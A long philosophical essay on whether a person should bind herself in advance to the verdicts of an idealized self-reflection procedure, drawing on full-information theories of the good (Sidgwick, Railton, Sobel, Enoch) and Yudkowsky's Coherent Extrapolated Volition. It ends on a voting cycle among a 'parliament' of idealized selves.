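# Should people precommit to outcomes that an idealized procedure endorses but they now find abhorrent?

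## What is being asked, and what would such a commitment look like?

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, had time to think and made no mistakes in her reasoning. Some hold the same about what is right. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and follow it through John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. These views are often called full-information theories, and philosophers still argue over them. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raised a new difficulty for Railton's version. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), applied a related idea to machines, proposing that a powerful AI do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer.

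Suppose a person could find out what she would want under those better conditions. Should she bind herself in advance to go along with it, even if it turns out to be something she now finds abhorrent?

Suppose a woman can authorize a process that she has good reason to trust. It will simulate several years of her own reflection, in which she reads, argues with people who disagree with her, and gets to know the people her choices affect. It can then act on her simulated self's conclusions by moving her money, signing contracts for her and booking her medical treatment. She knows roughly what she cares about today. Her son died six years ago, and she would not want to lose her grief for him. Her brother needs full-time nursing, which she pays for. She also knows that she has changed her mind about important things before and is mostly glad she did. Before authorizing the process, she must decide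 whether it has to show her the result and wait for her consent, or should go ahead regardless.

The simulated reflection is an *idealization procedure*, a specified way of improving a person's judgment (by adding information, time, coherence or discussion, say) whose output someone then consults. The output is the *verdict*. The improvement has to be specified because more facts and more discussion, for example, might lead to different verdicts. If the woman can see the verdict and refuse it, she has a *veto*. *Precommitment* is a step she takes now that removes her later power to refuse, or penalizes her for using it. Her *present endorsement* is what she, the actual woman, accepts once she has heard the verdict and as much of the reasoning as she can follow. A precommitment, unlike a veto, allows the verdict to be carried out without her present endorsement.

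### How this differs from hiding the cigarettes

Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* argues that having fewer options sometimes leaves a person better off, though it grants that most people prefer more. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* mentions that a person can precommit by penalizing the alternatives or by eliminating them. The woman could deposit a sum that she forfeits if she refuses the verdict, or she could permanently sign over her powers.

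Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes the familiar cases of precommitment, in which people know now what they want to do later, but also know that they will want something else when the time comes. For example, a traveler who knows he will want to watch the late movie, and wishes he wouldn't, asks for a hotel room without a television. The woman's case differs in two ways. First, the traveler knows exactly what he is ruling out, whereas she has no idea what she would be binding herself to do. Second, on the traditional account that Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, people precommit while calm to prevent decisions they would make in the grip of emotion. But she might refuse calmly, after understanding the verdict and thinking about it for a week.

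In Schelling's hardest-looking example, from an old film of *Moby Dick*, three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them not to, though he knows what is happening and what will happen to an untreated wound. Nobody thinks they did wrong, and Ahab later shows no sign of resenting it. But Ahab presumably wanted to live, before and after, and objected only to the means, whereas the woman may object to the end itself. Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and agreements of this kind are called "Ulysses contracts" after him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The woman's case adds a third candidate, a simulated woman whom neither the woman who signs nor the woman who later objects has met.

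### Surprising, incomprehensible and abhorrent verdicts

Many verdicts would be unwelcome without raising the hard question. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus is a version of him with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, which philosophers call an *ideal advisor*. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, which Lonnie finds distasteful. The verdict is surprising but can be explained. Once Lonnie learns he is dehydrated, he has reason by his own standards to put the milk down, and he is likely to endorse the verdict. He hardly needs a precommitment, except perhaps against the craving.

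An incomprehensible verdict raises a different problem, which is how far to trust an expert you cannot check. Suppose the simulated years leave the simulated woman thinking in concepts the real woman lacks, and the verdict is that the real woman should give half her savings to a project whose point nobody can explain in words she knows. She may well be uneasy, but she can't be repelled by the project, because she doesn't know what it is.

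Now suppose the verdict is that she should take a drug that will end her grief for her son. Or suppose it is that she should stop paying for her brother's nursing and let him go to a bad public ward, because the same money would save several strangers' lives. A verdict like this, the main subject here, is an *abhorrent verdict*: she understands what it would have her do, and to whom, and finds it repugnant, whether or not she follows every step of the reasoning.

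Defenders of these theories can also accept that such verdicts are possible. Railton concedes in a footnote that, on his account, some people might have an objective interest in things "wrong or repulsive". He would rather call those things immoral or ugly than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good, since some people may be made in such a way that they need them to flourish. The people who recoil in his footnote are onlookers, though, while the woman recoils from a verdict about her own good, which makes the verdict harder to accept.

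### Signing before, signing after

The woman could give up her veto before the simulation runs, or she could see the verdict first and then decide whether to bind herself to it.

Signing before there is a verdict looks easier to defend. She can't yet be repelled by the outcome, so she can judge the procedure on its general merits, much as people do better to agree on an arbitrator before they know who will win. She also isn't acting against any judgment she currently holds. Suppose instead that she waits until she knows that the verdict is to move her brother. If she accepts the reasons for it, she needs to bind herself only if she expects to waver. If she doesn't accept them, binding herself means acting against what she now believes. That would be *deference*, which means acting on another judge's verdict because it is that judge's verdict, without being persuaded by the reasons.

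Some of this advantage is an illusion, however. A woman who keeps her veto still gets every verdict she would accept on seeing it, so giving up the veto changes the outcome only where she would have refused, leaving aside the trouble and delay of deciding. Suppose she expects that she would accept 97 verdicts in 100 once she heard the explanation. Those 97 don't support signing early, since she would get them anyway. The case for signing has to rest on the other three, which she can't see yet and some of which may be abhorrent.

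### Whose life the verdict is about

The drug that would end the woman's grief mainly concerns her, unlike the plan to cut off her brother's nursing. Railton's account of the good covers only self-regarding verdicts. It describes what is non-morally good *for* Lonnie and leaves moral rightness to a separate theory. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies idealization to the word "right" as well. On that view, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells you that you would not want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

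The difference affects who may take the risk. If the woman commits to a verdict about her own grief and the procedure has gone wrong, she bears most of the loss, and people generally think she may take that sort of risk. Her brother hasn't agreed to anything, and her agreement doesn't permit anyone to do to him what she wasn't already permitted to do. This doesn't show that she should always keep a veto over verdicts about other people, because if the verdict about the money is correct, strangers die when she refuses it, and they didn't consent to her veto either.

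### Does the verdict make something good, or indicate that it is?

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reports and disputes an example from the philosopher David Enoch that shows an ambiguity in the discussion so far. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, a fresh battery would be pointless, because any reading would be correct.

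On the *evidential reading*, a verdict is evidence, perhaps very good evidence, about what is good or right, and it can be mistaken. On the *constitutive reading*, the verdict makes the thing good or right, so there is no independent truth against which it could be mistaken. Sobel expresses the constitutive idea by saying that the relevant desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it. Muehlhauser and Williamson call this contrast "metaphysical" against "epistemic". They say that most ideal advisor theorists are trying to define what it is for something to be of value to a person, while CEV, applied to one person, is a technique for finding out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to her.

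Enoch himself concluded that believers in the constitutive reading have no good reason to idealize anyone, since they have no independent truth to get closer to. Sobel replies with the example of ice cream tasters who want to know which flavor they like best. They cleanse their palates between samples so that each preference responds to what the flavor is really like. They therefore have a reason to improve the conditions of the test without supposing that some flavor is the correct one to prefer.

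If verdicts are evidence of what is right, the woman's horror at abandoning her brother may be evidence too. It may be the less reliable of the two, but when they conflict she has reason to doubt both. If the verdict constitutes what is right, she could still object that the procedure was the wrong one or that the machine ran it incorrectly, but her horror could not be evidence that the proper procedure, run correctly, gave the wrong answer. The case for precommitment therefore looks much stronger on the constitutive reading.

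The constitutive reading, on which the procedure's output is what makes something right, supports precommitment less strongly than it seems to. Arbital identifies rightness with the output of a full extrapolation that nobody can run. An actual AI could supply only an approximation, which might be wrong about that output, so even someone who accepts the constitutive reading would in practice be relying on fallible evidence of what is right. It is also hard to classify some theories as constitutive or evidential. Sobel lists Railton among the defenders of full-information accounts, yet Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make it true that clear fluids are good for him, and that those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to drink them. On this account, what Lonnie-Plus wants is closer to evidence of what is good for Lonnie than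 to what makes it good.

### The argument for precommitting

The case for giving up the veto comes to this:

1. The simulated woman, after years of informed reflection, judges what is good or right better than the actual woman does now.
2. A person should follow the verdict of a better judge in preference to her own.
3. When the verdict arrives, the actual woman may balk at it.
4. So she should bind herself now to carry it out.

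Premise 1 needs an account of why more information and reflection should give a simulated self any authority. It also requires that there be only one such self. If different orders of reading and experience would produce simulated women who disagree, "the better judge" doesn't refer to any particular one of them. The simulated woman's confidence in her own conclusions can't support the premise if the process that produced her also produced the standards by which she approves of that process.

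Premise 2 has well-known support from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it in its discussion of political authority, is the normal justification thesis. Normally, one person has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's directives than by weighing those reasons herself. Robert Paul Wolff held instead that every rational person has an inviolable duty always to act on her own moral assessment, so obeying anyone's order on any other ground is a failure. The woman might reply to Wolff that she would be obeying herself, but that helps only if the simulated woman still counts as her. Raz's thesis also has a condition, which is that the reasons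 must already apply to the person. If the verdict appeals to something unconnected to anything she cares about or could come to care about, it is doubtful that the verdict meets this condition. If it doesn't, premise 2 gives her no reason to obey.

Premise 3 is plainly true, but the argument also requires that her balking be a mistake. If revulsion is sometimes evidence that a procedure has gone wrong, she may be catching an error when she balks. Even if most of her refusals would be mistakes, the conclusion that she should give up the veto follows only if those mistakes would do more harm than the bad verdicts her veto would prevent.

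Proposals such as CEV apply the same argument to humanity instead of the woman, so a mistake in any premise would affect everyone. They also raise the question, which the four lines leave out, of what whoever or whatever enforces a commitment should do if the person who made it wants to be released. Schelling asked whether friends who promise to frustrate a man's later wishes must keep the promise after he releases them from it, and whether they may. An AI that holds the woman's signed authorization would face the same question if she told it to stop.

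## Why would an idealized self have authority over the present one?

The argument for giving up the veto began from the premise that the simulated woman judges better than the actual one. But most of the philosophers who developed full-information theories wanted to explain what makes something good for a person, not to find a better judge. They thought the explanation had to start from what she wants, but people often want things that do them no good. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. People can also lack a desire for something they would enjoy, as when someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and so may not want any. These philosophers therefore appealed to the desires people would have if they knew better, rather than the ones they actually have.

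### The theories, from Sidgwick to Smith

In a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* that Sobel quotes, Henry Sidgwick considers defining the good as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get it. The emotional part matters because someone deciding whether to emigrate could know the rents and wages in the new city and still not grasp what it is like to have no old friends within a thousand miles. Sidgwick didn't quite accept this definition. He thought common sense treats a person's good as something she has reason to aim at, and a forecast of her desires doesn't supply that reason.

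John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the idea to whole plans of life. On his account, a person's good depends on the plan she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had considered what it would be like to carry out each plan open to her. She would pick the one that best fulfilled her more fundamental desires. Rawls assumes that she reasons without error and isn't mistaken about what she wants.

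Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a test for individual desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person calls the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they bear on the desire. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Only facts and logic are supposed to influence the desire, so nobody may coax or threaten her. Brandt meant this as a claim about how human psychology works, and he accepted the odd result that a desire instilled in childhood so deeply that no facts can remove it counts as rational.

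On Railton's account, a person's good is what "he would want himself to want", or to pursue, if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes about facts or about means to his ends. The account involves two selves, the idealized one (Lonnie-Plus, in Railton's example) and the actual one (Lonnie).

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under conditions of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. We would have to imagine thoroughly what having it would be like, but we wouldn't have to know every fact about the world.

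Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), turned from a person's good to her reasons for action. On his account, she has reason to do in a given situation what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational. Being fully rational, for Smith, means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating correctly, which includes making her desires coherent. He also claims, as the other theories need not, that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. If they wouldn't, he thinks, there are no reasons of the kind people ordinarily talk about.

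Convergence would strengthen the case for obeying a verdict about somebody else. If Smith is right, and the simulation is close enough to fully rational, the woman can't dismiss the plan to move her brother to a public ward as a quirk of her simulated self, because anybody reasoning that well would want the same. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, finds convergence unlikely. He writes that immorality "seems mean and selfish", and he sees no more reason to expect a hidden incoherence in every immoral act than in making something ugly, which may involve only an aesthetic mistake.

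### Taking advice instead of copying

Railton's two selves solve a problem for any theory on which people should do what their informed selves would do. Suppose someone wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. She has a reason to look up the showtimes. Her fully informed self already knows them, so has no such reason. If she should simply copy her informed self, she shouldn't look them up, and she will probably miss the film.

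The remedy is to ask what the informed self would want the uninformed one to do, which is to look up the showtimes. Smith later called the two approaches the "example" and "advice" models, and illustrated the difference with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating loss and longs to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, he will hit the man. A rational advisor would know this and want him to smile and leave the court.

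The advisor therefore has to take the actual person as she is, including whatever is wrong with her. After her years of reflection, the simulated woman might find that she could move her brother without guilt, while the actual woman might never forgive herself. An ideal advisor has to take that misery into account, and it could be bad enough to change the advice. She might even advise the actual woman not to sign away her veto. Still, under the advice model, the woman's horror is only a harm for the advisor to weigh, not a sign that the advisor could be wrong.

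### What idealization fixes, and what it replaces

Idealization is most convincing where somebody has made a factual error. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin. Idealization also deals well with weakness of will. A man who has found a lump and decided to see a doctor puts off the call every morning because he is frightened. An advisor free of that fear would want him to call, or to have his sister do it. Inconsistency is a third case. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, imagines someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for her but doesn't believe that the activities that make up a philosopher's life are good for her. To be coherent, she would have to change her mind about one or the other.

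It is easy to see why these people should accept correction. The drinker wanted gin and the frightened man had already decided to see a doctor, so each has a desire or decision of his own that favors the correction. The confused philosopher at least has two beliefs that can't both stay as they are.

Replacing what someone wants for its own sake would be a much bigger step. Suppose the woman wants to keep her grief because she is afraid that without it she would forget her son. If the drug leaves her memories intact, her simulated self has found a mistake about means, and the woman may be relieved to hear it. But suppose she wants to grieve for its own sake, because she thinks that loving him now consists of grieving. If her simulated self is glad to be rid of the grief, the two want different things, and the simulated self hasn't found a better way to get what the actual woman wants. Donald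 Hubin, as Sobel reports, would base a person's reasons on her actual intrinsic desires, which are her desires for things for their own sake. Information then shows her how to satisfy them. If she gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it.

Idealization can also leave very strange ends unchanged. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is what's good for him. Sobel mentions two harder cases. Derek Parfit described someone who, even after flawless deliberation, has no motivation to avoid future agony, and Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent anorexic who can't stand being plump enough to stay alive. On Sobel's view, a defender of these theories can't simply forbid such ends, because the idealization has to be procedural. It may demand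 coherence or accurate forecasts, but it may not rule out any option in advance as unworthy of desire. The procedure also has to bring out what the person really cares about, since otherwise a rule that privileged whatever they want on Tuesdays would pass. These requirements don't guarantee that the result will be decent.

### Enoch's objection

Sobel and Hubin both belong to the family of views called subjectivism, on which a person's own attitudes make things good for her or give her reasons. Subjectivism is a form of the constitutive reading. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what business a subjectivist has improving anyone's desires in the first place. As Sobel presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

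1. The natural reason for improving a way of finding something out is that there is a truth independent of it, which the improved version will track more reliably.
2. Subjectivists think a person's desires ground her good, so there is no independent truth about her good for better desires to track.
3. So subjectivists can't give the natural reason for idealizing.
4. The concerns that make subjectivism attractive favor the desires a person actually has, so a subjectivist who prefers idealized desires needs some special reason.
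5. The other reasons on offer fail.
6. So subjectivists have no good reason to idealize.

The example of the watch with the fresh battery supports step 1. If the argument works, subjectivists must either stick to actual desires, which gives them a well-motivated theory that recommends drinking petrol, or idealize, which gives them better answers but no reason for idealizing that they are entitled to offer.

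The argument depends mostly on step 5. One reason for idealizing is that the theory then gives the right answers about what is good for people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he replies that many theories could be built to fit the same answers, and a good theory needs something else in its favor. Another reason, which Lewis suggested, comes from ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desires that result. Enoch agrees that people do this but disputes what it shows. In his view, people ordinarily assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things just are valuable, and they use their imagination to detect which.

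Enoch admits that his argument does not count against a revisionary subjectivist, who says that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps the parts worth keeping, including the habit of trusting informed desires. Sobel points out that this weakens the conclusion considerably, since Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories in something like that spirit. But if the simulated self's authority comes from a proposal to reform the concept of value, the woman can ask why she should accept the reform, especially after seeing a verdict that horrifies her.

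### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the obvious reason for idealizing, which Sidgwick's "perfect forecast" already suggests. Information lets a person know what an option is really like. Idealization therefore has a truth to get right, as Enoch demands, but that truth is about what living with the option would be like, and it doesn't settle what she should want. The ice cream tasters want to learn what each flavor is like in the same way, and the test's designer can run it double-blind without knowing who will prefer what.

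In Sobel's view, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart does want to marry him in one sense, but her desire is for the happy marriage she falsely imagines. A desire she would keep after learning what the marriage would be like is more truly a desire *for* it. So a subjectivist who favors informed desires is only applying the idea that what matters is whether a person wants the thing.

Enoch also attacks step 4. He thinks only actual desires connect a person to her good closely enough for subjectivism. But travelers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a traveler to refuse to ask because the desires she would form after hearing the answer aren't her own. And if every actual desire counts, so do the ones a person disowns, such as a recovering addict's craving. A theory that gives those desires authority doesn't seem to connect a person to her good more closely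 than a theory that appeals to idealized desires.

A referee told Sobel that the tasting analogy has a weakness. Presumably the tasters already wanted a flavor they would enjoy, so they learn only which ice cream has it. That is information about means, which even Hubin would welcome. Sobel answers that Enoch can't make this objection, because Enoch also demands that Hubin justify counting only intrinsic desires. This seems right as a reply to Enoch, but it doesn't help with the woman, who can object to a change in her ends without sharing any of Enoch's views about subjectivism.

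Enoch maintained his charge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel. He starts again from the observation that philosophers who base moral or other normative facts on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Someone who shares his doubts could grant Sobel that accurate desires perhaps form a natural group, but still ask why the accuracy of the valuer's picture should matter if valuing creates value. The question is easy to answer for ice cream, because nobody wants to choose a flavor based on a lingering taste of toothpaste, but harder when the accurate picture leaves someone wanting a different kind of life.

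Other subjectivists would rather do without idealization. A common argument for idealization is that oppressed people adapt their desires to what they can get, so satisfying those desires doesn't show that they are doing well. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions to erase or replace such attitudes. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that a simpler subjectivism can answer the question that led Marko Jurjako to rely on an idealized agent. On views like these, the simulated woman could still provide useful information, but her preferences would have no authority over the present self.

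### Dorsey's alternative

Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked that idealization can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. As Kelley explains the distinction, a theorist can ask what a person *would* value if she were fully informed and rational, and let those hypothetical values determine her good. Or the theorist can let her actual values determine her good, and use ideal conditions only to establish what those values are. Dorsey takes the second approach. He identifies valuing with a kind of belief, so something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it good for her, were her beliefs about her own good coherent and had she fully considered what the thing might be like.

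This is a more modest use of the simulation. The woman believes that her grief is good for her. She may also believe that nothing that keeps her from remembering her son clearly could be good for her. If it turns out, on full consideration, that the grief keeps her from remembering him clearly, she has to give up one of these beliefs. The verdict would then be about what she already values. The case would be different if she acquired new values over several simulated years.

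Kelley's own objection to such a theory is the case of Felicity, a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She has a happy marriage, children who love her, and a successful career, and she dies painlessly at eighty-five. Her beliefs are coherent, and she would keep them however carefully she considered her life. On Dorsey's account, nothing benefited her after she changed her mind, which is hard to believe. In Kelley's second case, Mallory shares Felicity's view and is tortured daily in a secret prison. If Dorsey's account is extended in the natural way to what is bad for people, nothing harms her. The simulated woman spends years reading and arguing, and she could reach the same conclusion as Felicity. It would be reckless to treat her conclusion as settling whether the drug or its side effects could be bad for the actual woman.

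### How far the authority reaches

If Enoch is right, and the woman doesn't take the revisionary way out, she has good reason to defer to her simulated self only if there is an independent truth that the simulation helps to track. The verdict can then be wrong, just as a watch with a new battery can be. People know that new batteries help because they can compare one clock with another. The woman can check her simulated self's predictions about how a drug will affect her memory, but she has no comparable way to check its verdict on whether she ought to keep grieving. She might still have reasons to trust the procedure, but she can't trust it on the grounds that its output is correct by definition.

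If Sobel is right, the woman's simulated self can have authority without an independent truth about her good, but only to the extent that it is better acquainted with her options. He says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't supply an accurate forecast. (Whether any one mind could hold accurate forecasts of every life open to a person is a further problem.) In the simulation, the woman might spend time with people who recovered from a long grief and learn what their days are like. A change of mind based on what she learned would have authority. She might also come to want the drug because her simulated friends think grief is self-indulgent and she has grown tired of arguing with them. On Sobel's account, that change of mind has no authority, even if both changes happened in the same years and she is equally sure of them. If the simulation's verdict doesn't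 separate the two, she can't tell how much of it she has reason to follow.

His defense is also too narrow for the woman's case. The 2009 reply is about well-being, and in *How to be a Subjectivist* he says that a sensible subjectivist won't try to ground morality in a person's attitudes. The simulated woman's informed preferences might therefore determine whether the actual woman is better off without her grief, but not whether it would be right to move her brother to the ward. To have authority on that question, her simulated self would need either the convergence that Smith hoped for or some claim to be a reliable judge of what is right.

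## Is there a single fully informed self to obey?

A properly run simulation may not produce one woman with one verdict, as this report has so far implied. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that no such advisor is available and called the full-information approach "unworkable", though he is himself a subjectivist. The philosopher Ben Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2017 collection *From Valuing to Value*, considers Sobel's argument the most serious objection to subjectivism raised in thirty years. Muehlhauser and Williamson divide it into four problems.

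### Too many voices

People's outlooks change, so a person has a different idealized self for each stage of her life. If we idealize the woman as she was a month after the funeral, we may get someone who would refuse the drug no matter what. If we idealize her as she is today, or as she will be at seventy, we may get a different answer. These selves are all equally idealized versions of her.

She could pick one, but it's hard to say why the version from this March should outrank the one from next March. Using the version from the end of her life, when she will have the most experience, doesn't help much, because her life could end in many different ways, and her decision about the drug will affect how it ends. She could combine the versions, but if one rates the drug 8 out of 10 and another rates it 3, they may not be using the same scale. Muehlhauser and Williamson liken this to the old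 problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's. Or she could maintain that full information would make all the versions agree, but she would need an argument for that. Her contract settles the matter by accident, since the simulation starts from whoever she is on the day she signs.

### Living every life

An advisor also has to learn what each option is like. Sobel holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has fought in a war can't then experience a sheltered life as sheltered people do. Don Loeb, another critic of these theories, added that repetition changes people's reactions, so an advisor who lived a thousand lives in a row might be bored or bitter for most of them. The best remedy Sobel could find was amnesia, where the advisor forgets each life before starting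 the next and gets all her memories back at the end.

Restoring the advisor's memories causes trouble too. Suppose she lives one life in which she takes the drug and another in which she refuses it. In the first, she remembers her son fondly and sleeps well. In the second, she thinks that missing him every day is how she goes on loving him. Then her memories of both lives return, and she has to judge them from a standpoint she held in neither. She may now see the calm as a betrayal or the grief as a waste, though neither felt that way at the time. Suddenly remembering a life is so unlike living it that she may no longer be able to tell what it was worth.

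The process might also drive her insane. The theory could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, just as it already stipulates that she reasons well. But perhaps anyone similar enough to the woman to speak for her would break down under the memories of a thousand lives, in which case nobody could meet that condition. One can reply that this treats the advisor too much like an ordinary human, and that a mind with far more memory and composure would cope.

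That's a fair reply, but J. David Velleman's argument against Brandt poses a problem for it. No human being can know everything, so making the woman know everything would mean altering her mind substantially, and there are many different ways to do that. One would enlarge her memory and leave her temperament alone, while another would dull her emotions so that she could bear what she remembered. If these altered versions of her would want different things, there may be no fact about what she would want if she knew everything.

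Suppose the advisor comes through all this intact. She has now known lives of great richness, and she may see the woman's life as the woman would see her own after a severe brain injury. She might advise that the woman would be better off dead. Sobel can accept that death is sometimes good for a person, but he worries that the advisor would judge the woman's life by how far it falls below her own, and so would condemn a life that is worth living.

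An advisor like that would presumably prefer to raise the woman to her own level, but that helps only if somebody can. A more promising reply is to correct the bias. In experiments, people typically weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, which leads them into inconsistent choices. That gives us some independent reason to have the advisor compare lives directly instead of treating her own as the baseline, which would probably prevent this particular verdict. But if the woman has given up her veto, somebody has to think of the correction before the simulation runs.

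### Could one person appreciate every life?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of an ideal advisor is incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one.

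Norlin objects that Rosati doesn't show that such an advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to "vexing problems". This seems right. A good novelist can enter into both a cruel character and a kind one and still know which she would rather be, though perhaps she never enters into either completely. Norlin also points out that Rosati's argument applies only to accounts on which a person must know everything about her options. If an account required only that a person know everything she can know, Rosati herself might accept it.

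Sobel has since softened his position too. In a postscript to the 1994 paper, as Bramble reports, he suggests that the advisor might need only a series of comparisons between pairs of lives, without comparing every life to every other. Or she might not need to compare lives at all, and could instead rate a single life by how far the person's preferences are satisfied within it, at 74 percent, for example. Bramble doubts that pairwise comparisons would add up to a reasonably detailed ranking, and he doesn't see how someone's preferences about her own life could be well informed if she knew little about the alternatives.

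For the woman, one pair might be enough, since she wants to know whether to take the drug. But it's the kind of pair Rosati had in mind, because a person who grieves and a person who doesn't will notice and care about different things. Her contract asks for several years of reflection, not omniscience. This much more modest idealization avoids the worst of these objections, but somebody has to decide what goes into the procedure, in what order, and when it stops.

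### The order of the reading

Two runs of the simulation could start from the woman as she is today and give her the same three years of material in a different order. In one run, she first gets to know the patients on the public ward and their families, and only then reads the arguments for treating strangers' lives as equal to her brother's. By then she is sure that she owes him something she doesn't owe a stranger, so she looks for the flaw in any argument that denies it. In the other run, she reads the arguments first and can't answer them. She arrives on the ward already thinking of her brother's nursing as money that could have saved several people. The families move her, but she puts that down to their being in front of her. Both simulated women end up with the same facts and neither has made an error in reasoning, but one would keep paying for the nursing and the other would stop.

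This is *path dependence*, and some of it is just error. If each simulated woman learns how the other run went, one of them might realize that she rushed the reading because the ward had worn her out, and this new information would correct her error. But suppose each fully understands the other's history and still concludes that the other had the bad luck to start in the wrong place. It's hard to see what further fact would settle the matter. On the evidential reading, they can't both be right about what to do, so their disagreement is a reason to trust the procedure less. On the constitutive reading, both have an equal claim to be the standard.

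In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that the difficulty is widespread. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants things like health, happiness and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a green-tech banker in Brussels, and a violent eco-terrorist who loves her comrades and finds the planning stimulating. Someone who believes in objective values can rule out the terrorist, but a subjectivist can't if the terrorist is coherent and well informed. The terrorist and the more peaceful selves would probably find each other repulsive, partly because they all started out as the same person.

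Horne raises two objections to the rule that Greenie should obey whichever ideal self is most like her actual self. First, it is unclear whether to measure the likeness by how many of her desires survive, how strong they are, or how long she has had them. Second, Horne thinks every ideal self is equally Greenie, only better informed, so none gets extra authority by resembling her on the day of the test. The rule might appeal to the woman because it would exclude most abhorrent verdicts. But if she would accept nearly everything that remained, she would hardly need to precommit.

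### Where to stop

A longer procedure might not help. Suppose the woman suspects that three simulated years are too few and asks for thirty, with ten copies of herself checking each step. The copies might share a blind spot, so she wants someone to check them, and then someone to check the checkers. Wherever she stops, she can ask whether she would have stopped there if she had thought a little longer.

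Researchers also have to decide when to stop. A historian leaves the archive when another month there probably wouldn't change her conclusions. The woman can use the same rule if she treats the procedure's verdict as evidence of what is right. The rule works less well if the procedure is what makes the answer right. If thirty years would give a different answer from three, whoever picks the number of years is partly deciding what is right.

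She could use the procedure she favors now, but then idealization could correct any of her present opinions except those about procedures. Or she could use the procedure her idealized self would favor. But to find out which one that is, she would first need a procedure for idealizing herself, and the resulting self may well approve of whichever procedure produced it.

### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that there are many idealized selves. Their model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, simulates versions of a person from various starting times and along different paths, then appoints some to a parliament where they vote and make trades. Nobody needs amnesia, because no member has to live more than one life. Muehlhauser and Williamson think the model avoids all but one of Sobel's problems. Members who have lived splendid lives might share the prejudice of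 Sobel's advisor, who thinks the actual person would be better off dead. They also admit that no member could compare her own life with all the others. And if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

The parliament is only meant to supply evidence, so it needn't be perfect. It does need to return an answer, though. Suppose the woman's parliament has three members, who are considering three plans for her brother:

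- **A:** He stays in his present nursing care.
- **B:** He moves to the public ward, and the woman gives the money she saves to strangers.
- **C:** He moves in with the woman, who nurses him herself and gives the money she saves to strangers.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious self, who thinks nursing him would wreck her health | A | B | C |
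| The impartial self, who wants to give away as much as possible | B | C | A |
| The devoted self, who wants him close to her | C | A | B |

The cautious and devoted selves prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The cautious and impartial selves prefer B to C, so B beats C. The impartial and devoted selves prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever plan the parliament adopts, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

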